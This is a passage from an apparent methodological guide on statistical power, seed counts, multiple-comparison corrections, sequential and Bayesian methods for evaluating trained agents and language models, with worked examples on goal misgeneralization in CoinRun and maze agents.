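The sign-flip test is exact only if positive and negative differences of the same size are equally likely under the null hypothesis. A minority goal can violate this assumption. Suppose a change of condition raises the preference scores of nine agents in ten by 0.05 and lowers the tenth's by 0.45, so the true mean difference is zero. A sample of ten agents has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of including only agents whose scores rise, and the test then gives p = 0.002. A t test also fails on such a sample, because the differences have no spread. Both tests would correctly detect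 that the condition affects the agents but wrongly indicate that the average effect is not zero.

### Several conditions at once

A researcher who tests ten condition changes that have no effect on behavior, each on separate agents and at the 0.05 level, has a 40% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps this chance to at most 5% whether or not the tests are independent.

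Testing Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 11 pairs of objects would require a significance level of 0.05/11, or 0.0045, for each pair. The multiplier then rises from 1.96 to 2.84, and the example with a spread of 0.37 needs 47 seeds instead of 27. Testing 11 pairs instead of one therefore takes less than twice as many seeds, so correcting for a moderate number of conditions is practical if researchers plan for it.

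Exact tests make the correction much harder to satisfy with few seeds. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) compares programs that control electric vehicle charging, using seven paired seeds per configuration. The paper states that the compute budget determined this number and that it makes no claim of adequate power. A Bonferroni correction for one family of 24 comparisons would require p-values below 0.0021, but an exact test on seven pairs can't produce one below 0.0156. At least ten pairs would be needed for any comparison to pass.

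Holm's method also keeps the chance of any false positive below 5% and is never less powerful than Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest of *m* p-values with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. When a study screens many conditions to find candidates for further work, researchers may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

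Reveron-Fonseca combined Holm's method with sign-flip tests and a minimum effect size. Before training the agents for the second part of his study, he decided to count a difference only if it was at least 15 points. In one comparison, the network with memory scored 3.3 points higher than an equally large network that had no memory but was told the current time step. The corrected p-value was 0.041, but he recorded the hypothesis as unsupported because the difference was below his 15-point minimum. In another comparison, erasing the network's memory at every step reduced success by 28 points. Success fell for all 20 seeds, which gives the smallest p-value the test can produce with 20 pairs, about 0.000002.

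Testing an agent repeatedly during training also increases the number of comparisons. Colas and colleagues suggest deciding in advance how many checkpoints must show a significant difference. If the rule is 50 out of 100, testing each checkpoint at a significance level of 0.025 is enough. Without a real difference, the expected number of false positives is 2.5, and a count that averages 2.5 can reach 50 at most 5% of the time, even though the checkpoints of one run are strongly correlated.

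### Does the effect itself change?

Researchers often want to know whether a training method makes agents less sensitive to a change in the test, for example whether it reduces the drop in coin collection when the coin moves. Such an effect is an interaction, a difference between two differences.

Measuring an interaction takes far more agents than measuring a simple difference. Suppose each of the four combinations of training method and test condition has its own agents, and the four means have equal error variance. The variance of a simple difference is the sum of two of these error variances, and the variance of the interaction is the sum of four, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes twice as many seeds per combination. If the interaction is half as large as the simple difference, δ² in the formula falls to a quarter, which multiplies the number of seeds by another four.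 The experiment then needs eight times as many seeds per combination and, with four combinations instead of two, 16 times as many agents in total.

Testing the same agents with the coin in both places doesn't change these ratios, because comparing training methods involves two groups of paired differences instead of one. In the example with a spread of 0.37, detecting a drop of 0.20 under one method takes 27 agents, while detecting that another method reduces the drop to 0.10 takes 215 agents per method.

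Researchers sometimes avoid the extra training runs by testing each method separately and reporting that the drop was significant under one but not the other. This doesn't show that the drops differ. Suppose they are 0.20 and 0.10, each with a standard error of 0.07. Their p-values are 0.004 and 0.15, but the difference between the drops is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.10, which gives a p-value of 0.31.

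### Significant results that are too large

A study with too few seeds usually misses a real difference. When it does find one, it tends to exaggerate the size, because only an overestimate is large enough to be statistically significant. The table shows this for a true difference of 0.20 and a known standard deviation of 0.37.

| Agents | Power | Smallest significant estimate | Average significant estimate |
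|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 27 | 80% | 0.14 | 0.22 |

With five agents, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 60% too large, and their average is more than double the true value. If researchers publish mainly significant results, most published estimates from five-seed studies will be inflated in this way. A t test has even less power with five agents, about 16%, because it has to estimate the spread.

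Exaggerated estimates also lead later studies to use too few agents. A team that assumes the published 0.42 is accurate will calculate that it needs about eight agents. Its actual power will be around 26%, so it will probably conclude that the finding doesn't replicate.

SAC and TD3 differed by 0.93 standard deviations. Colas and colleagues estimate that a study with five seeds per algorithm could reliably detect only a difference three to four times as large. Their simulations suggest a factor closer to two, since five seeds gave 77% power to detect a difference of two standard deviations. Few changes to a training method have effects as large as either estimate.

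### Adding seeds in batches

Nobody knows the spread or the true difference in advance, so the number of runs needed is uncertain. Training a few agents, running a test, and training more if the result isn't significant inflates the false positive rate unless the significance threshold is adjusted for the repeated tests. Five unadjusted tests at the 0.05 level, one after each of five equal batches, produce a false positive about 14% of the time.

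Sequential designs allow such repeated looks by making each test stricter. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) adapts a design from clinical trials to reinforcement learning. The researcher fixes the batch size and the maximum number of batches, then trains one batch of agents per algorithm at a time and runs a permutation test on all the scores so far. Each test may use only its share of the total 5% error. The experiment stops when a test finds a difference or the batches run out.

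In an experiment with up to five batches of five agents per algorithm, the first test may use an error of at most 1%. The first ten scores can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, ignoring which group is which. Since 1/126 is about 0.8%, the experiment can stop after the first batch only if the observed split is the most extreme one, with every agent from one algorithm outscoring every agent from the other. Detecting a smaller difference takes more batches.

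On the SAC and TD3 scores that Colas and colleagues published, AdaStop reached 82% power with an average of about 12 seeds per algorithm and a maximum of 20, while fixed-size tests needed 15 seeds for 80%. The reduction in seeds is modest here, but can be much larger when the difference is obvious. When Mathieu and colleagues compared four algorithms on HalfCheetah, every comparison with SAC was settled after five seeds, while comparisons that found no difference used all 30.

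Very small batches don't work. With two batches of two agents, the power was 0.5%, because there were too few permutations to give a small p-value. Mathieu and colleagues recommend setting the maximum at 30 or more seeds per algorithm, even if the experiment will often stop sooner. Most researchers train far fewer. Of the 18 papers they found at the 2022 ICML conference that used the MuJoCo simulator, 11 used three to five runs and only three used more than ten.

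AdaStop's error rate is guaranteed when testing whether two algorithms produce the same distribution of scores, but only approximate when testing whether their means are equal. In one simulation, both algorithms had the same mean, but one produced mostly ordinary agents and 10% exceptional ones. AdaStop declared a difference in up to 20% of experiments, four times the nominal rate. A training procedure that gives one agent in ten a different goal would produce scores like these, so a researcher should plot the scores before concluding that the means differ.

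Stopping early also exaggerates the effect, as low power does, because an experiment is most likely to stop when its estimate happens to be too large. Researchers who care about the size of a difference can train a few more agents after the test has stopped and estimate the difference from those agents alone. AdaStop compares separately trained groups. When the same agents are tested under both conditions, a sequential test would have to randomly flip the sign of each agent's difference between conditions instead of shuffling group labels.

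### Should researchers use significance tests at all?

Agarwal and colleagues recommend confidence intervals instead of significance tests, partly because readers often take "not significant" to mean there is no effect. And with enough data, even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant.

Researchers who prefer confidence intervals can still plan the number of seeds. A 95% interval of ±*h* around the mean requires about 1.96² *V*/*h*² agents, where *V* is the variance. With a standard deviation of 0.37, an interval of ±0.10 requires 53 agents.

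Colas et al. and Mathieu et al. defend statistical tests because researchers have to make decisions, such as whether one algorithm is better or whether to train more agents, and a test limits how often those decisions are wrong. If a paper reports a confidence interval instead and readers check whether it includes zero, they are still performing a test, and with few runs it may be a worse one. When DDPG was compared with itself, the bootstrap interval was wrong about twice as often as it should have been, whereas an exact permutation test keeps its false-positive rate within the chosen limit at any sample size.

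The objection about trivial effects matters little for most studies of trained agents, because they have far too few seeds to detect one. The objection about misreading a nonsignificant result is much more serious, because nearly every result with five seeds is nonsignificant. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* offers a sensible compromise, which is to report the size of the difference first, then its interval and the conditions under which it holds, and the p-value last.

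To claim equivalence, meaning that a change of condition makes no important difference, researchers choose a margin in advance and check that the whole interval for the difference lies inside it. With a true difference of zero, a margin of ±0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.37, they need about 144 agents for an 80% chance of success. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports an interval from −0.023 to 0.069 for its three-pair pilot and concludes that this is too wide to rule out a useful benefit.

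### Small gains in language models

Reinforcement learning is now also a standard way to train language models, and many papers there report improvements of a few percentage points from one to three runs. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, calculates how many runs such claims need. In Verma's experiments, runs that differed only in seed had a standard deviation of about 5 points. With 80% power, the formula for two separate groups then gives the following numbers of runs.

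| True gain | Seeds per method |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 |
| 3 points | 44 |
| 2 points | 99 |

Verma admits that most of the small gains in the guide's own experiments don't meet this standard. With three seeds per method and the same spread, a t test has 80% power only for gains of about 15 points.

Verma also points out that reducing the spread may take less compute than adding seeds. In one comparison, models stored at a precision of 4 bits per weight had about a third of the standard deviation of the 16-bit models. Because the formula contains the variance, the number of seeds required fell by a factor of nine, from 56 to about 7. Using 4-bit models helps only if the researcher's claim is about those models or if the effect is the same at both precisions, which would need its own test.

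## What can be claimed when only one or a few agents can be trained?

Developers usually train a large language model only once, because a second run would take as much computing as the first. Researchers need at least two agents to estimate the spread between seeds, but with one they can still make claims about that particular agent. Their sample is then the set of prompts or tasks they test it on. Prompts correspond to levels, and repeated answers to one prompt correspond to repeated episodes.

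A claim about the particular agent tested is often enough. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how that model behaves, not how models trained from other seeds would have behaved. But testing one model more thoroughly won't show that a training method produces a certain goal.

### Clustered standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of similar questions. The standard error then describes how much the model's score would vary with other questions of the same kind. But questions often come in groups. The reading test DROP, for example, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get several questions wrong.

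Let $d_{i,c}$ be the score on question *i* in group *c* minus the mean score over all *n* questions, and SE the ordinary standard error. Miller's clustered standard error is then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\,\sum_{i\neq j} d_{i,c}\,d_{j,c}}$$

Each product uses the scores of two questions from the same group. It is positive if both scores lie on the same side of the mean, so groups with similar scores increase the standard error. If scores within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error.

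For example, suppose a researcher tests a model's preference between options A and B in ten scenarios, each worded in ten ways. The model chooses A for every wording of six scenarios and B for every wording of the other four. Its preference score for A is 0.60, with an ordinary standard error of 0.049, so the 95% interval just excludes 0.50. Each scenario has 90 ordered pairs of different wordings. The products are 0.4² in the first six scenarios and 0.6² in the other four, and they add up to 216. The clustered standard error is therefore √(0.0024 + 216/100²), or 0.155, the same as for ten independent answers. The interval now runs from about 0.30 to 0.90. (With only ten groups even this is slightly too narrow, and a multiplier of 2.26 is safer than 1.96.)

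Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic's models on three real tests.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

DROP's 9,622 questions are about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. In Miller's data, the standard error is about three times as large as it would be for independent questions, because many of the questions share a passage. The documentation for *evalci* (2026), a program that calculates such errors, instead attributes the threefold difference to repeated answers to the same question.

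To compare two test conditions, the researcher can subtract the two scores for each prompt and apply the same formula to the differences. Miller uses this method to compare two models. A significant result shows that these two models differ on questions of this kind. It doesn't show that their training methods have different effects, for the same reason that the two halves of Hurlbert's field can differ even if the herbicide has no effect.

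Tests of agents often have more than two levels. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) evaluates models that operate apps, with several scenarios per app and sometimes several configurations of the environment. Its bootstrap resamples scenarios within each app, then configurations, then individual attempts. Resampling only the attempts would ignore differences in difficulty between scenarios and make the intervals far too narrow. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also carries uncertainty from one level to the next. It recommends checking individual scenarios as well as the average, since the model with the best average may not be the best in every scenario.

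### Repeated answers and temperature

Asking the same question *K* times reduces only the noise in the answers. Miller shows that if the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the variance of the mean score is (1 + 2/*K*)/3 times the variance with one answer per question. Two answers per question reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and the reduction can never exceed two thirds.

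Repeats can help even less with agents. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports that on most of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, a model either succeeded at every attempt or failed at every one. If that were true of all tasks, ten attempts per task would be no more informative than one.

Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words, because this changes the behavior being measured. At temperature zero, a model that gives option A a 55% probability in a one-word answer will choose A every time, so a weak preference looks like a complete one. In Miller's example with evenly spread success rates, the variance between questions also triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. An estimate from one answer per question is then no more precise than before, and repeating the questions no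 longer helps.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

Luettgau and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, fit mixed models like the one described earlier, but with Bayesian methods. Before seeing the data, the researcher states a prior, which is a probability distribution for each unknown quantity. The program then combines the prior with the data to produce a posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability.

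These models estimate all groups together and pull each group's estimate toward the overall mean, which is called partial pooling. In the simplest case, the weight on a group's own average is

$$w = \frac{b^2}{b^2 + v/n}$$

where *b* is the standard deviation between groups, *v* the variance of a single outcome and *n* the number of outcomes in the group. Suppose a model succeeds in nine of ten attempts at one type of task and in 60% of attempts overall, and let *v* be 0.25. If *b* is 0.1, the weight is 0.29 and the estimate for this type is 69%. If *b* is 0.3, the weight is 0.78 and the estimate is 83%. With 1,000 attempts, both values of *b* would give an estimate close to 90%.

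Partial pooling is useful when each attempt takes a lot of compute. Luettgau and colleagues analyzed 11,650 attempts at GAIA by four language models, with about ten attempts per task in each setting. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at all three difficulty levels, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks. A beta-binomial model, which lets success rates vary from task to task, fitted these pass-or-fail results much better than a binomial model.

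*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares such models with three simpler methods, including a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. When the amount of data changed, the Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning moved only a quarter as much as the bootstrap estimates. This stability doesn't show that the Bayesian estimates are more accurate, because a strong prior keeps estimates stable when data are scarce, whether or not the prior is correct.

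Luettgau and colleagues respond to the objection that priors are subjective by arguing that researchers state them openly, so others can criticize them. They also recommend simulating data from the prior to see whether it looks plausible. They don't report refitting their models with different priors, and at least one of their priors deserves that check. In one analysis, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, but the prior puts 95% probability on a standard deviation between domains of less than 0.2 in log-odds, or about 5 percentage points near a success rate of 50%.

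With 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning answers, the data easily outweigh this prior for the two scores, but not for the spread between domains, which is estimated from only two domains. A rough calculation puts the model's estimate of that spread at about 0.35 in log-odds, while the two observed scores have a standard deviation of 1.26. A prediction for a third domain would therefore be much too confident.

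Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is also risky. They accept equivalence if the narrower credible interval lies entirely inside the wider one. But an interval can be wide because one model had few attempts, so a researcher could "establish" equivalence by collecting less data. Choosing an equivalence margin in advance avoids this.

Simpler Bayesian methods are available if there is no grouping to model. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) puts a prior on the probabilities of the possible outcomes for each question. With a uniform prior, nine successes in ten attempts give an estimate of 10/12, or 83%. The prior can also include evidence from earlier tests, if the researcher can justify it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents software that mainly follows the conventional approach, and argues that reporting no uncertainty is far more dangerous than choosing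 the wrong school of statistics. That is reasonable for one model tested on hundreds of prompts, where Bayesian and conventional methods usually give similar intervals.

### A prior cannot replace the missing seeds

None of Luettgau and colleagues' examples includes the training seed as a level. A researcher could add that level, and the program would produce an interval for the training procedure even with a single agent, but the prior would determine the interval's width.

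Suppose one agent chooses the gem in 90% of a very large number of episodes, a log-odds of 2.2. Let σ be the standard deviation of log-odds across seeds. If the researcher knows nothing else about the training procedure, the 95% interval for the typical agent it produces is 2.2 ± 1.96σ. The table converts this interval to percentages.

| Assumed σ | 95% interval for the typical agent |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% to 92% |
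| 0.5 | 77% to 96% |
| 1.0 | 56% to 98% |
| 1.5 | 32% to 99% |

The agent's episodes fit every row equally well. The estimate also depends on the prior for the mean. Luettgau and colleagues often give the overall log-odds a normal prior centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. With a σ of 1.5, this prior would lower the estimate for the typical agent from 90% to 66%.

Researchers can still use the table to judge how large σ would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The table also shows that researchers with only one agent need evidence about σ from another source. There are three common substitutes for retraining the full model.

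| Substitute | Variation it captures | Variation it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the last training stage | Data order, sampled answers and any new weights in that stage | Initial weights and data order in earlier stages |
| Retraining smaller models | Randomness in every stage that is repeated | Changes in seed variance with model size |
| Comparing checkpoints of one run | Changes over training and sensitivity to the stopping point | Differences between independent runs |

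### Repeating the last stage

Fine-tuning takes much less computing than pretraining, so researchers can often repeat it. Mao and colleagues, whose random-reward experiments came up earlier, also ran larger ones with up to 32 seeds. Every run started from the same saved version of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights). That version scored 20.5% on 200 arithmetic problems, and the training rewarded each answer by a coin flip. They count the training seeds as the sample, and note that using 200 test questions does not make up for having few training runs.

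After training on ordinary arithmetic problems, the 32 models scored between 0 and 78%. Three had improved by more than 10 points, and 15 had fallen to 5% or lower. All runs used the same test questions, and the models always gave their most likely answer, so the spread cannot be due to the choice of questions or to random sampling during the test.

None of the first eight seeds improved by more than 10 points. With zero out of eight, the exact upper limit for the share of seeds that improve this much is still 37%, but a researcher who stopped there could easily have concluded that random rewards never help. With all 32 seeds, the interval for that share is 2% to 25%.

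The spread between seeds depended heavily on the training text. When Mao and colleagues replaced the entire prompt, including the instruction to solve a math problem, with random fragments of text, all 32 models finished between 14.5% and 23%. The standard deviation was about 1.7 points, compared with 19 for the ordinary problems. The standard deviation between seeds can therefore differ about tenfold between fine-tuning experiments, even when they use the same starting model, training algorithm and number of updates, as these did.

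Some of this variation may be in how the models write their answers. In a related set of experiments, 15 randomly rewarded runs ended with scores of at least 50%. When Mao and colleagues counted only answers in the requested format, the best of these runs scored 43% and most scored zero. A study of unintended behavior should check whether its seeds differ in the behavior itself or only in features of the output, such as format, that affect the automated score.

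Researchers can't learn the effect of the pretraining seed by repeating only the last stage of training, no matter how many times they repeat it, just as they can't learn how implementations differ by running more seeds from one codebase. D'Amour and colleagues used 5 pretrained BERT models and fine-tuned each one 20 times. With this design, researchers can estimate the variation from both stages, though five models give only a rough estimate for pretraining.

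### Retraining smaller models

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated pretraining with ten seeds for each of five language model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed changed both the initial weights and how the training text was arranged into batches.

Average accuracy on standard tests was similar across seeds, but the individual answers were not. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

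$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. If the models spread their answers evenly over four options, $p_e$ is 0.25 and $p_o$ is 0.625, so two models with nearly the same accuracy gave different answers to more than a third of the questions. As with MultiBERTs, the 25 BERT models trained from different seeds, a stable average says little about whether more specific behavior is stable.

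Van der Wal and colleagues flagged two of 50 training runs, both among the ten largest models, as outliers because their accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. With 50 runs and four tests, chance alone could produce a few such scores. But these were also the only two runs in which the training loss suddenly jumped, which is stronger evidence that they differed from the rest.

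Two outliers in 50 runs give a 95% interval of 0.5% to 14% for the outlier rate, but it is doubtful that one rate applies to all model sizes. If unstable runs become more common as models grow, estimates based on small models will understate the risk for larger ones. Accuracy dropped partway through training at every size except the largest, but the models' internal representations of grammar and meaning developed in much the same way at all five sizes.

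The original Pythia models range up to 12 billion parameters, about 29 times the largest size that van der Wal and colleagues repeated. They mention an earlier project that trained ten models of 7 billion parameters from different seeds, so repeating pretraining at that size is possible, if rare. A researcher who uses small models to choose σ in the table above should at least try a value twice as large. If small models suggest 0.5, doubling it widens the interval from 77–96% to 56–98%.

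### Comparing checkpoints of one run

Developers often save checkpoints during training, and testing them requires no further training. But each checkpoint continues from the previous one, so they all share the same initial weights, data order and effects of chance events early in training. They also differ in how long they have trained. The spread between their results therefore mixes chance with systematic change over training, and doesn't show how much the results depend on what the checkpoints share.

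In van der Wal and colleagues' data, a model's answers late in training agreed more and more with those of its final checkpoint, while agreement between seeds stayed at about 0.5. The last few checkpoints of a run can therefore look very consistent even though another seed would have answered many questions differently.

Treating checkpoints from one run as separate seeds can make a confidence interval much too narrow. Suppose ten checkpoints have no systematic trend, and the scores of any two have a correlation of 0.8 because they share a seed. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8, or 8.2, so the ten checkpoints are equivalent to 10/8.2, or about 1.2, independent runs. The spread between their scores also underestimates the variation between seeds, because the seed's effect is the same for every checkpoint in the run. A researcher who treats them as ten seeds will therefore report a standard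 error that is too small by a factor of about 6. Estimating the correlation requires more than one run.

Checkpoints saved close together in training can also differ more than one would expect. Mao and colleagues took twelve checkpoints from mid-training, the stage in which OLMo-2 learns from selected, higher-quality text, and trained each with four seeds, this time rewarding correct answers. Only three of the 48 runs ended below 90%, and all three started from the checkpoint saved after 9 billion tokens (pieces of text) of that stage. If the three failures were spread at random over the runs, they would all share a checkpoint about 0.3% of the time. All eight runs from the neighboring checkpoints, at 5 and 13 billion tokens, scored at least 98.5%.

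A researcher who repeats the last stage of training should therefore start from several neighboring checkpoints if they are available. This can show that a conclusion depends on one unlucky starting point, but not that it depends on the pretraining seed.

The choice of checkpoint within the last stage also matters. In the random-reward experiments that started from mid-training checkpoints, 35 of 96 runs scored at least 50% at one of the scheduled tests, but only 15 still did at the end. One run in another experiment reached 86% after 300 updates and ended at 22.5% after 500. Reporting each run's best checkpoint would make such gains look more common and more lasting than they were.

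Checkpoints are useful for studying how one model changed. Mao and colleagues found that early versions of OLMo-2 hardly improved under any reward, later ones improved when correct answers were rewarded, and some mid-training versions also improved under random rewards. They repeated the reward training with several seeds at every checkpoint and averaged the results for each seed before comparing pretraining with mid-training. But all these checkpoints come from a single pretraining run, so the order of the three stages is an observation about one model's history. Mao and colleagues saw a similar order in OLMo-3, while SmolLM2 hadn't reached the third stage at any checkpoint they tested.

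### Training a second or third agent

Even one more full training run makes a procedure-level estimate possible, though very imprecise. With two agents, the 95% t interval for the mean extends 12.7 standard errors on either side. If they score 0.90 and 0.80, the interval is 0.85 ± 0.64. With three agents, the multiplier falls to 4.3, but the estimated standard deviation is still imprecise. For bell-shaped scores, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

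A second agent is more useful for testing the claim that the seed doesn't matter. If the two agents clearly differ over many prompts, and only the seed changed between the runs, the claim is false. Agreement is weak evidence for the claim, because two agents can often agree even when the seed matters. If half of all seeds produce one goal and half produce another, two agents will agree half the time. If one seed in ten produces a different goal from the rest, two agents will agree 82% of the time, and three will all agree 73% of the time.

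## When does a reliable difference support a claim about a goal?

A difference is reliable if it recurs when researchers train new agents from new seeds, but it is valid evidence for a claim only if they interpret it correctly. Training agents from more seeds helps only with reliability. If two explanations predict the same result, researchers can't distinguish between them any better with a thousand agents than with ten.

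### A memory advantage that was mostly a clock

Reveron-Fonseca's network with memory beat the one without by 25 points and was ahead on 29 of 30 seeds, so the difference was very reliable. Memory may have helped the agent remember where things are, since it sees only part of the grid. But the network with memory also had 3.9 times as many weights and could count steps, and either of these could also explain the difference. Counting steps is useful in this task because an episode ends after 32 steps and the reward for picking up the ball falls from 1 to 0.1 over that time.

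In the second part of his study, he trained new agents for longer and gave some of them the current time step as an extra input. He used 20 seeds for the three main networks and 10 for the others, and ran each agent four times on 64 levels that no agent had seen.

| Network | Told the time step? | Success |
|---|---|---|
| With memory | No | 95.0% |
| With memory, erased at every step | No | 67.0% |
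| With memory, erased at every step | Yes | 91.5% |
| Without memory, same size | No | 65.1% |
| Without memory, same size | Yes | 91.7% |
| Without memory, a quarter of the size | No | 61.9% |
| Without memory, a quarter of the size | Yes | 90.7% |
| Sees its last four observations | Yes | 74.2% |

The smallest network and the one with memory differ by 34 points. Size accounts for 9% of that gap, the time step for 78% and everything else for 13%. The advantage in the first part of the study was real, but most of it did not come from remembering the scene.

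Reveron-Fonseca found that erasing the agent's memory at every step lowered performance by 28 points, but giving the erased network the time restored about 24 of them. The drop alone could have misled him into concluding that the agent needs to remember what it saw. The recovery shows that knowing the time is enough to do nearly as well, but not that the intact network uses its memory as a clock. He also found that a linear formula could predict the time step from the network's memory with an R² of 0.84, but the memory of an untrained network already gave 0.52.

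The network given its last four observations did worse than networks given only the time, although it had more information. Success rates therefore also depend on how easily each network learns, which is another reason not to treat a gap in success rates between two architectures as the value of one ability.

The network with memory scored 3.3 points higher than a network of equal size that knew the time, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 6.0. This difference was statistically significant but below his 15-point minimum. More seeds would have made the estimate more precise without raising it to 15 points.

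### What each candidate goal predicts

The maze agents that chose a yellow gem over a red line had the same problem. They did so reliably, but a preference for color over shape was only one explanation, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that much of the behavior came from which color grid an agent relied on. A researcher can guard against this by writing down, before the test, what each candidate goal predicts in each condition. For CoinRun, where the coin always lay next to a wall at the right end of the training levels, the predictions are as follows.

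| Condition | "Get the coin" | "Move right" | "Move to the end wall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end, as in training | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| Coin in a random place | Goes to the coin | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| End wall that the agent can pass through | Depends on where the coin is | Passes through | Stops at the wall or returns to it |

Moving the coin separates the first goal from the other two, but even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it somewhat less often than this baseline. The coin seems to have attracted them slightly, or attracted some of them, so it is fair to say that they generally, but not completely, ignored it.

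To support a claim about a goal, the agents also have to remain capable in the altered levels. Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stuck agents on levels like those in training, and those counts are weak evidence of capability in the altered ones. But their count of misgeneralization includes a capability check, because an agent has to miss the coin and still reach the end of the level to be counted.

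Dropping failed episodes instead of making such a check can bias the comparison. Suppose that under both test conditions, an agent sets off for a gem in 50 of 100 episodes and for a line in the other 50. In the second condition, 25 of the attempts to reach the line run out of time. Excluding those episodes raises the gem's share from 50% to 67% (50 of 75), although the agent sets off for the gem equally often in both conditions.

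### The wall test

To distinguish "move right" from "move to the end wall", Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and passed through it every time. This is strong evidence against "move to the end wall" as a description of what the agent does. But agents in CoinRun start on the left, so "move right" and "move away from the start" still predict the same behavior. Starting the agent in the middle of a level, with room on both sides, would help to distinguish them.

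The training algorithm also trains a critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward and helps to improve the policy. The critic gave its highest values when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. Its estimates showed no discernible difference when a coin was visible. Someone who studied only the critic would have concluded that the goal was the wall, but the agent's actions fit "move right". A claim about an agent's goal should therefore specify whether it concerns the agent's actions or an internal part of the system.

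Langosco and colleagues don't state how many agents produced the 114 cases. If it was one agent, the exact 95% interval for its chance of not passing through is 0 to 3.2%. But a claim about the training procedure would then have a sample of one agent, and the interval for the share of seeds that produce such agents would be 2.5% to 100%. If ten agents produced the cases and all behaved alike, the lower limit rises to 69%. They report that the agents' main behavior was consistent across seeds, which makes a very low share implausible, but that behavior is running past the coin, which "move to the end wall" also predicts.

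The 114 cases also leave out every episode in which the agent died or got stuck before reaching the wall. This hardly matters if such failures are rare and unrelated to what the agent would have done at the wall.

### Likelihood ratios

When two candidate goals make numerical predictions, a likelihood ratio measures how strongly the data favor one over the other. It is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Suppose that an agent with the goal "get the coin" would collect a randomly placed coin in 90% of episodes, and that an agent with the goal "move right" would collect it in 20%, by accident. If the agent collects the coin in *k* of *E* episodes, the ratio in favor of "move right" is

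$$\mathrm{LR} = \left(\frac{0.2}{0.9}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.8}{0.1}\right)^{E-k}$$

Each episode in which the agent misses the coin multiplies the likelihood ratio of "move right" to "get the coin" by 8, and each episode in which it collects the coin multiplies the ratio by 0.22. If the agent collects two coins in ten episodes, the ratio is about 830,000. Someone who thought "get the coin" was 100 times as likely as "move right" before the test should then think "move right" is about 8,300 times as likely as "get the coin".

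One claim about the training procedure is that 90% of seeds produce agents that move right and the rest produce agents that seek the coin. A competing claim is that the split is 50/50. The table shows both ratios when only one agent has been trained.

| Episodes | Coins collected | Ratio for the agent's goal | Ratio for the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 1.62 |
| 5 | 1 | 910 | 1.80 |
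| 10 | 2 | 830,000 | 1.80 |
| 100 | 20 | about 10⁵⁹ | 1.80 |

The last column can't rise above 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, the ratio we would get if we knew this agent's goal with certainty. Ten agents that all move right give a ratio of 1.8¹⁰, or 357. If one of the ten seeks the coin, the ratio falls to about 40.

A few episodes are enough to answer the agent-level question in this example because the predictions are far apart. If "get the coin" predicted 30% instead of 90%, reaching a ratio of 1,000 would typically take about 270 episodes instead of 5 or 6. Choosing a test condition where the candidate goals predict very different behavior is often more effective than running more episodes.

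The favored goal can be wrong even when the ratio is large. Suppose the agent collects the coin in 50 of 100 episodes. The ratio in favor of "move right" is then about 3 trillion, although an agent with that goal would be expected to collect only 20 coins, and 50 is more than seven standard errors above that. Both goals fit the data badly, and the ratio is large only because the other goal fits even worse. Researchers should therefore check that the favored goal also fits the data on its own.

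The comparison should also include the possibility that the agent has no goal at all. Langosco and colleagues build this into their formal definition of goal misgeneralization. They average the probability of an agent's path over many possible goals and compare it with an average over many fixed rules that react only to what is directly in front of the agent. In a 20 × 20 grid, the probability that a path to the goal's former location came from a goal-directed agent was 0.9999. For a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route, the probability was 0.07. They scripted these paths rather than taking them from trained agents, and they write that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

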